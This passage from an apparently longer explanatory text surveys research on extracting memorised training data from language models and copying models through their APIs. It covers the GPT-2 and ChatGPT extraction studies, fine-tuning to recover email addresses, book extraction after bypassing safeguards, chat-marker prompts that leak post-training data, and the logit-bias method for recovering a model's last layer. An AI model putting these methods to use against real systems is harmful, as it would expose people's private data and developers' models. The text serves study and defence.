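where *p* is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is 1,000. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but so does a sample that repeats "I love you" forty times or counts from 1 to 100.

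To filter out such samples, the researchers compared perplexity with a second estimate of how predictable the text ought to be. One estimate came from zlib, a common compression program that shortens text by exploiting repetition:

score = log P / (length of the text after compression)

Forty repetitions of a phrase compress to almost nothing, which keeps the score from being low. A random serial number barely compresses, so if the model still predicts it easily, the number was almost certainly in the training data. Other rankings compared GPT-2 with its smaller versions, which can memorise less, or compared a text with a lower-case copy. The likelihood-ratio attack of the following year relies on a similar comparison.

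Six rankings of three batches made 18 lists. The researchers picked 100 candidates from the top 1,000 of each list, searched for all 1,800 on Google, and asked OpenAI to look them up in the training data. They identified 604 distinct memorised passages, about one candidate in three. The ranking made a large difference, as these counts of memorised passages per 100 candidates show:

| Ranking | Started from nothing | Random start | Started from web text |
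|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with compressed length | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lower-case copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Compression found the most passages, but they tended to be common ones such as news headlines and software licences. Comparison with a smaller GPT-2 was better at finding rare text.

Most of the 604 passages were harmless. The biggest groups were news, log files, and licences or terms of use. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, split evenly between private individuals and businesses. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number, all correct. Another contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document. Some passages came from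 web pages whose owners had since removed the text.

The model also combined true fragments into false statements. In one sample, it described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but attributed it to someone killed in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. An attacker who believed such output would be misled, and anyone who published it could harm the shooting victim's reputation.

The 604 passages amount to 0.1 per cent of the 600,000 samples, but this is a very loose lower bound because the researchers examined only 1,800 samples.

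### What makes a model memorise

What an attacker can extract depends most on repetition in the training data. One page in GPT-2's training set contained a list of Reddit links, some repeated many times. Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the part that all these links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. Of the links they tested, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every one that occurred at least 33 times on the page and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages before training, but this did not remove repetition within a single page.

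*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models reproduce a passage depending on how many copies of it are in the training data. On average, models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, so over this range the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. Models very rarely generated passages that occurred only once, and the rankings from the GPT-2 attack did little better than chance at recognising them.

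To measure the other causes, researchers needed models of different sizes with known training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used the open GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced exactly the next 50 tokens. In their main sample, which deliberately included many repeated passages, the memorised share rose with the logarithm of three quantities.

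- Size of the model: ten times as many weights added 19 percentage points, so doubling the weights added about 6.
- Copies in the training data: the share was low for passages with only a few copies and rose steadily with each multiplication of that number.
- Length of the prompt: the largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450.

To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a text continues, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent, so most of GPT-Neo's successes must come from having seen the passages in training.

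The percentages come from a sample rich in duplicates and would be much lower for typical text. Using a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who prompted the largest model with the right openings could recover at least 1 per cent of the Pile. Model size is not enough to compare memorisation across families. A 66-billion-weight model from Meta's OPT family memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, although much of the Pile was in its training data. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and the researchers could not tell which change made the difference.

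Unlike the other two factors, prompt length affects only how much memorised text an attacker can extract, not how much the model has memorised. A longer prompt also helps the attacker less than it would appear from the numbers, because someone who can supply the first 450 tokens of a 500-token letter already has most of the letter.

### Removing duplicates

If repetition causes much of the leakage, developers can reduce it by deleting copies before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built tools for this and found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Unlike differential privacy, then, this defence does not require developers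 to sacrifice accuracy for privacy. Kandpal and colleagues drew a million samples each from a model trained on C4 and one trained on the cleaned version, and found that the second produced about 20 times less training text.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without deduplication. Deduplication cut the share of passages that the model memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but did not reduce it among those with more than about 100. They suspect that deduplication tools miss near-copies. If the hospital keeps five drafts of a referral letter that differ by a date or a few sentences, a program that looks for long identical strings may leave many of the shared passages in place, along with the patient's name in all five. Deduplication also offers no proof of protection, so the hospital could not use it to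 promise any patient that her record is safe.

### ChatGPT and the fallback to memorised text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, replaced the slow manual checking of the GPT-2 study with an automatic search. They counted an output as extracted if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched the training data. They chose this threshold by comparing the datasets with news articles too recent to be in them. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no run longer than 25 tokens with the datasets, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe. According to Cooper (2026), a co-author of the 2023 paper, in the note *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 50 tokens is about 37 words and has become the minimum standard in the field.

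"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" first repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine open models, generating a billion tokens from each. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences of training text. The original attack had therefore worked far better than its 604 confirmed examples suggested, and its count had been limited by the difficulty of verifying matches. Deduplication also looked less effective than it had before, since two models trained on deduplicated data leaked only slightly less in total than their counterparts.

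ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. OpenAI had aligned the model by training it further, largely on human ratings, to act as a helpful assistant. An aligned model answers a message instead of simply continuing it, so the GPT-2 method works poorly. With that method, only 0.02 per cent of the tokens ChatGPT generated belonged to memorised sequences, compared with at least 0.85 per cent for a related OpenAI model without the chat format.

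The researchers then found that an odd but innocuous request eventually made the model stop responding like an assistant and produce text resembling its original training data. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from the training data. The rate of memorised text was about 150 times higher than with the earlier method. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the request acted like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model starts a new text. They tested this explanation only on another model.

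The researchers spent $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others included poems, computer code, abstracts of research papers and a Bitcoin address. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal information, such as telephone numbers, email addresses or postal addresses.

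OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers checked these passages against a nine-terabyte collection of web text, which they built from four large public datasets. Building the index and running all the searches in the study took three weeks on a large rented server, and the $200 does not include the rental cost. When the researchers looked up 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70.

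To estimate how much more text they could have extracted, the researchers used a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number seen, counting repeats. Of the distinct passages extracted from ChatGPT, 93 per cent had appeared only once and most of the rest only a few times, so by that rule roughly four in five further memorised passages would have been new. Using the method, they projected that at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences could be extracted.

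Nasr and colleagues considered even this figure far too low, because in tests on an open model the method needed vastly more data before it became accurate. They argued that if ChatGPT resembled that model, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This second estimate is less certain than the first, because it relies on a comparison with a model of six billion weights, and OpenAI has not published the size or training data of the model behind ChatGPT.

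The researchers noticed the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. In their paper, they thanked OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the flaw and wrote that the same request did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

But blocking one request does not remove the memorised text from the weights. In a further test, the researchers gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, each without its last 50 tokens. It supplied the exact ending in only 3.5 per cent of cases, although it had produced all of these passages before. The related model without the chat format did so in 75 per cent. A developer who ran this test only on the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing.

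By the time the paper's conference version appeared at ICLR 2025, the team had a second way around alignment. Cooper recounts that a co-author used OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface to train ChatGPT further and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. Another group had already used that interface to look for email addresses.

### The email addresses of New York Times staff

In November 2023, Rui Zhu, a doctoral student at Indiana University, wrote to a *New York Times* reporter that he had obtained the reporter's email address from GPT-3.5. Zhu and his colleagues had extracted work and personal email addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees, according to Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), a reprint of the reporter's article.

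Zhu also co-wrote *The Janus Interface* (2023), the paper by Chen, Yan and colleagues that describes the group's method. In its experiments with GPT-2, most layers kept the association between a name and an address, and only the last layer lost it, although models seem to forget personal details as training goes on. Fine-tuning on a few correct pairs of names and addresses largely restored that layer, and the model could then give addresses for people not in the examples. OpenAI had opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to customers in August 2023.

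In their main test on GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ten names and addresses from the Enron emails. When asked about other people in the collection, the model gave the correct address in 69.9 per cent of cases. Prompts that only overcame the model's refusals produced an address in 83 per cent of cases, but never the correct one. Chen and colleagues reported the results to OpenAI, which acknowledged them.

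The 69.9 per cent figure probably overstates how much the model memorised about individuals. Companies tend to build addresses from names according to a fixed pattern, and a model may need only ten examples to learn it. The group's results for GPT-2 support this. The largest version gave the right address for 35.2 per cent of all people in the Enron test, but for only 3.7 per cent of those whose address was outside Enron's domain. The same doubt applies to work addresses at a newspaper, which an outsider could often guess without a language model. Personal addresses follow no such pattern, so correct ones are much better evidence of memorisation.

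### What an attacker would have gained

The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT were untargeted, meaning the attacker collected whatever the model produced and could not choose whose data it was. Carlini and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to measure memorisation in general and did not want to build a tool for use against particular people. A blackmailer with a specific victim in mind could have spent $200 on ChatGPT and recovered only text unrelated to that person, such as terms of service, poems and a stranger's fax number.

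In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular piece of information and must already know something that leads to it. Chen and colleagues started from a person's name and needed a few other people's correct addresses for the fine-tuning. Al Sahili and colleagues gave their attacker the true beginning of each text. They describe targeted attacks as harder than untargeted ones, where any memorised passage counts as a success. To extract a neighbour's referral letter from the hospital's model, an attacker would probably need its opening lines, since the hospital's standard salutation alone would fit thousands of other letters.

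Most of the recovered text was also already public. For ChatGPT, this follows from the method, because the researchers counted a passage only if they found it in datasets that anyone can download or, in the manual check, on the web. An attacker could have obtained those passages for free. The remaining output may have included text that was never public, but the attacker would have had no reliable way to tell it from text the model had made up. When Nasr and colleagues ranked outputs by the ratio of perplexity to compressed length, they found a little over 30 per cent of the top candidates on the web.

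The people concerned still suffered some harm. A model can expose a telephone number posted for users of a software project to strangers who would never have seen the original page, and it can keep producing text that its author has taken down. The *Times* reporter wrote that the email address was no secret either, but called Zhu's message alarming.

The experiments are more worrying for models trained on private data. Only the Google check in the GPT-2 pipeline depends on the training text being public, and a criminal can partly replace it, for example by dialing a telephone number or testing a password he finds. If the hospital trained a language model on its correspondence and let customers query it freely, even an untargeted attack could expose patients, because almost any letter it extracted would be confidential.

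## Extraction since 2025: whole books and post-training data

The longest passage that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters, about two printed pages. By 2025, researchers could extract entire novels from some language models, starting with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 of these models in 2025 and found that some models had memorised whole books almost word for word. Given a short opening, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the full text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

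Someone with a model's weights can see the probability of every possible next word and choose how the model picks among them. Customers of a commercial service have much less control, and the provider has usually trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The Llama results therefore left open whether these customers could recover the same books.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

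Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of their thirteen books were in copyright in the United States, and they chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them well.

In the first phase, the researchers gave the model the first part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue the text word for word. They continued to the next phase only if an unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60 per cent of the rest of the opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

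In the second phase, they repeatedly asked for more text until the model refused or wrote a closing phrase such as "THE END", or until they reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied nothing further from the book, so the rest had to come from the model.

A model that writes 80,000 words about Harry Potter will match the real book in many short phrases by chance, and the researchers needed a measure that ignores these. Their program finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in both texts. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discards any block shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards everything under 100 words. If *m* is the number of matching words that remain and |*B*| is the length of the book in words,

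near-verbatim recall = *m* / |*B*|

Words in the gaps do not count towards *m*. The program can also miss passages that the model produces out of order, so it tends to underestimate how much the model reproduces.

As a negative control, the researchers used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. The first phase failed on every model, as it should have, so they never ran the second phase on a book the models could not have seen. Other runs provide a similar check. In one, Grok 3 wrote more than 26,000 words in response to the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and the program counted none of them as extracted.

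The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The costs cover the second phase only.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost | Range of costs, all books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | $11.17 to $189.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | $0.06 to $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | $0.94 to $167.76 |
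| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | $0.16 to $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall, such as 92.3 per cent for Claude, without explaining the difference.

Most other books yielded far less, and recall was at most 10 per cent in most runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94 per cent of three more books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, of which only *1984* is still under US copyright. It also reproduced 70 per cent of *The Hobbit*. The researchers spent $189 trying to extract *Beloved* from Claude and recovered 2 per cent. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, failed in the first phase on all four models.

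GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of extracted text. A more intensive procedure that used more of the book's text recovered more. Ahmed and colleagues also adjusted the settings separately for each model, and they warn against ranking the models by these results.

The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. After 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, although Anthropic had by then removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat website. All the models in these book experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how much text an attacker could extract from their replacements.

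Famous novels are also unusually easy to extract, because many copies and quotations of them circulate on the web, and repetition in the training data greatly increases memorisation. The success with *Harry Potter* is therefore weak evidence that anyone could extract a referral letter that occurs once in the hospital's archive.

### One attempt or three hundred

Most tests of memorisation give the model one chance to complete a passage. But a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may fail once and succeed later. Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely the model is to produce the passage. For an ending of *T* tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₜ after a given opening, that probability is

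*p* = ∏ᵢ Pr( *z*ᵢ | opening, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ₋₁ )

Small uncertainties compound over a long passage. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 98 per cent, *p* is about 36 per cent. At 90 per cent per token, *p* falls to about 0.5 per cent.

An attacker can make up for a low *p* with more attempts. The chance that all *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

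1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success when *p* is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1 per cent. If the hospital tests its model once on each letter, it will miss a letter with a *p* of 1 per cent 99 times out of 100, but an attacker with the letter's opening and a few hundred queries will probably obtain the rest. He still has to recognise the true ending, which would appear about three times in 300 answers. To pick it out, he would need repetition among the answers, a membership score or outside knowledge.

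Developers can calculate *p* without sampling, using the model's probabilities from a single pass over the text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An older Llama model with 13 billion weights produces the exact continuation of one passage with a probability of 14.3 per cent, or about once in seven attempts. The standard test, which always takes the most probable next token, produces a slightly different text and so counts the passage as not extracted.

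A slightly different text would still be a copy for most purposes, and a patient's letter with one altered word would still expose her. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact continuation and two close variants have a combined probability of 35.8 per cent. To measure the full risk, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of all acceptable variants. This is impossible to do directly because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

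Cooper and colleagues reduced the work with a version of beam search. At each step, the program extends a small number of partial continuations, typically 20, and keeps only the most probable. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the true text. The sum is a useful lower bound on the risk because nearly all of the other variants have negligible probability. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

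The method identified 2.57 per cent of Wikipedia passages as extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42 per cent when only exact copies counted. For some passages, the probability was zero for an exact copy but over 85 per cent for a near copy, so a developer who looked only for exact copies would have judged them safe. The calculation requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces hide, so it is mainly useful to developers and to anyone who has obtained the weights.

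### Recovering post-training data

After a model learns from a huge general collection of text, developers usually give it post-training, using much smaller sets of questions, answers and tasks to teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. These sets can be expensive to produce, and companies treat them as trade secrets. A competitor does not need an exact copy, because a reworded exercise can teach a model just as well.

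Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered post-training data with a simple prompt. Chat models learn special markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, and developers typically introduce these markers only in post-training. The researchers gave the model only the start of a conversation, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then wrote a user's question itself, often followed by an answer, in the style of its post-training data.

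To check whether these were real training examples, the researchers used OLMo 2 13B, a model with published training data. They looked for the closest match to each generated text among the 939,000 examples used in the first stage of the model's post-training. They first scored similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and treated a text as memorised if it scored above 0.9. Hardly any of the 100,000 generated texts did.

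Barbero and colleagues then used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This revealed far more matches. In one case, the language model generated a multiple-choice question with the same equation, the same correct answer and almost the same working as a training example, but with different wrong options. The edit-based score was 0.699, well below the threshold, while the embedding score was 0.986. They estimate that matching by characters undercounts the extractable data by a factor of at least ten.

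Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long exact match. School arithmetic follows templates, and a model that has learned a template can write a new question that resembles an old one. The researchers chose their threshold of 0.95 by inspecting examples, and a different threshold would change the count. This uncertainty matters less if the attacker wants useful training material. When the researchers trained a base model on data generated this way, it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. They also extracted examples used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good answers.

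The attack does not immediately apply to closed commercial models, because the provider's software inserts the markers and customers normally cannot control them. A thief who had copied the weights could insert the markers freely. Barbero and colleagues also point out that if a model repeats its training examples, a company that distills it by training on its outputs is partly training on the original developer's data.

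### How long a match has to be

A dispute in 2026 shows how much a claim about memorisation can depend on the measure used. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. In one version, they trained the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other authors' books and compared the output with the originals. Across 81 books, they reported that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words.

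Cooper, who co-authored both the study by Ahmed and colleagues and the one on near-verbatim risk, published a detailed critique of the paper by Liu and colleagues. Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction but rejects the percentages. Liu and colleagues counted a word as covered if it belonged to any run of five matching words in any output, whereas the usual minimum for extraction is about 37 words. They also generated 100 outputs for each passage, which gave short phrases like "two cups on the table" many chances to match by coincidence.

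The summaries are a second problem because they were about half as long as the passages they described, followed the same order and often used the same distinctive words. A capable model could reassemble some of the author's phrases from them without having memorised the book. Liu and colleagues removed matches that repeated five or more consecutive words from the summary, but this does not remove phrases that the model assembled from separate words in it.

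Cooper argues that they should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. They instead ran a control in which they fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories rather than real novels. GPT-4o then scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although it reproduced no more than 18 consecutive words of the book in any single output. Cooper notes that the same score cannot mean almost no extraction in the control and extraction of a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

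Cooper also complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. The current text gives their lengths, and the figures support much of the criticism. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, coverage averaged 48.5 per cent, but 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6 per cent of the covered words, or roughly 3 per cent of an average book.

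The same breakdown shows that a few books were memorised on a large scale. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 44 per cent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Coincidence and leakage from the summaries cannot plausibly explain runs of that length.

In the current text, Liu and colleagues also estimate chance matches by comparing each book with outputs written from summaries of unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1 per cent, well below their main results. This estimate accounts for common phrases, but it cannot measure leakage, because a summary of one novel does not contain the names and events of another. They also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its passage and the longest match the model produced. This is some evidence against leakage as the main cause of the longest matches, but weaker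 evidence about the five-word runs that dominate the percentages.

Another test supports the claim that safety training can hide memorised text without removing it. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after instruction training. The earlier version reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words from a book. Instruction training suppressed most of this, but fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought much of it back. ChatGPT had shown a similar pattern in 2023.

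Cooper separates three questions that are often confused in discussions of such results: what the weights contain (memorisation), what the model outputs (extraction), and whether the output could replace the original, which matters in copyright law. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the matching fragments were scattered across outputs 100 times as long as the book, and the user needed the book to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book, which is far more than the price of a copy.

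### Extraction as evidence in court

The clearest cases of extraction outside research come from copyright lawsuits, where the plaintiff already has the text and wants to prove that the model can reproduce it. In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of its articles. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. It said the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that included parts of the articles.

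If OpenAI is right about the number of attempts, the examples may be weak evidence of what ordinary users see, but they would still be evidence of memorisation. For example, 30,000 attempts spread evenly over the 100 articles would be 300 per article, enough to find a text that the model reproduces once in 100 tries. A model that had never seen an article would not produce several hundred words of it even in 300 million tries.

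Courts have disagreed about the legal status of memorisation. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics in the model's outputs and those memorised in its weights could be infringing copies. Simple prompts had been enough to obtain the lyrics. OpenAI has appealed.

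In the same month, the High Court in London ruled against the photo agency Getty Images on a similar point. It found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store its training data. Liu and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, suggest that the court might have decided otherwise if it had seen evidence of copies in the weights. They add that such evidence would matter to developers who train a model in one country and sell it in another, because a model that contains copies could infringe wherever they distribute it.

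In the United States, the dispute is mainly about fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, two federal judges ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both noted that the authors had not shown the models reproduced substantial parts of their books. Ahmed and colleagues have since shown that one of Anthropic's models could reproduce substantial parts of at least a few books after they bypassed its safeguards.

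Cooper wrote the critique partly because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* and wanted to cite it. They may also be interested in the paper's argument that developers trained on pirated copies. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in at least one of two well-known pirate collections, and about 90 per cent of the extracted passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two large collections of web text. But when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13 per cent still had no match, so most of the long passages could have come from ordinary web pages.

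### Output filters

The US Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that, in a fair-use case, copying whole works for training counts less heavily against a developer whose safeguards effectively prevent infringing outputs. One such safeguard is an output filter, which compares the model's answer with protected text and blocks the answer if they match.

Google uses a filter with Gemini to detect recitation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro began to reproduce certain books, the filter returned an empty answer with a notice that it had detected recitation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the notice also named the book, and the empty answers lowered some of Gemini's scores. Ahmed and colleagues encountered the same filter but still recovered three quarters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* after changing their settings.

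An exact-match filter will miss close paraphrases and texts with a few altered words. A looser filter catches more of these but also blocks legitimate quotations and stock phrases. Both can recognise only the texts the provider has given them. This is manageable for published books, but the hospital would have to give its filter the confidential records of all 200,000 patients, or at least fingerprints of them, and the filter's database would become another target for thieves.

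The filter's response can also leak information. If the hospital's system blocked an answer because it matched a patient's letter, the attacker would learn that the letter was in the protected collection and that his guess was close. He would learn less from an unexplained refusal than from a notice like Gemini's, but he could still compare which questions the system refused.

A filter on the provider's servers does not remove memorised text from the weights. Someone who has copied the weights file can run the model without the filter.

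## Copying a model through its API

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still try to infer them from the model's answers. Researchers had done this with small, simple networks, but their methods do not work on large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they were the first to extract precise information about a commercial language model's internals by querying it. They began at the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word.

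### What the scores reveal

A language model first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector, and *h* is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix **W** with *h* columns and one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one score per token:

*z* = **W** · *g*(*p*)

where *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) the hidden vector. A final step converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. The smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it calculates 32,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers.

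Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four words and a width of 2. An attacker sends three prompts and sees these scores:

| Word | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| cough | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| rash | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| pain | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Every number in column C is twice the number in column A minus the number in column B. The attacker therefore learns nothing new from the third answer, and the answer to any further prompt would also be some combination of A and B. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is 2 here, the same as the width.

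For a real model, the attacker collects *n* score vectors and makes them the columns of a matrix **Q**. Since **Q** = **W** · **H**, where the columns of **H** are the hidden vectors, the rank of **Q** cannot exceed *h*. The rank almost always reaches *h* when the attacker uses more than *h* varied prompts.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. Directions that come from the model are much larger than those that come from rounding, so the attacker sorts the sizes from largest to smallest and counts those before the steepest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising once the researchers had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts. For the smallest GPT-2, which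 has a width of 768, the count was 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same data also reveal the last layer. In the toy case, the attacker can simply put columns A and B side by side:

| Word | True weights | Attacker's version |
|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| cough | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| rash | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| pain | (2, −1) | (5, 0) |

The numbers differ, but the rows are related in the same way in both versions. The row for "rash" is the sum of the rows for "fever" and "cough", and the row for "pain" is twice the first row minus the second. The attacker has found **W** · **G**, where **G** is an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. More queries would not reveal **G**, because a model with the last layer **W** · **G** and the hidden vectors **G**⁻¹ · *g*(*p*) would give exactly the same scores.

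### From restricted answers to full scores

None of the commercial interfaces that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned raw scores. But OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bonus or penalty to the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias that developers use to steer the output. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the raw scores.

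The attacker adds a large bonus *B* to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside *R*, the token that was already in first place. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from all five, so this amount cancels when he compares two of them. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities he sees, then

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = (*y*ᵢ − *y*_R) − *B*

For example, if the bonus is 50 and token *i* ends up 38 above *R*, its real score is 12 below *R*'s. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. He needs the scores of only slightly more than *h* tokens per prompt to find the width, but those of the whole vocabulary to recover the last layer.

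OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five models that it offered on 1 January 2024, and confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
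| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the last layer of only two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The researchers later deleted the data, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths they had found for two GPT-3.5 models.

In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed is to forbid customers from using logit bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still adjust a token's bias until the token just becomes the model's first choice, and the size of the bias then reveals the token's score. The best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the original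 attack. Removing logit bias would stop every version in the paper, but customers would lose a useful feature, and the researchers suspect that other settings could leak scores too.

The hospital's model might be easier to attack than OpenAI's if its interface returns a probability for every diagnosis, because the attacker can take logarithms of the probabilities and needs no bonus. But the attack works only when a model has more outputs than its width. With 300 diagnoses and a width of 1,000, the rank could not exceed 300, and the attacker would learn only that the width is at least 300.

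### One layer of many

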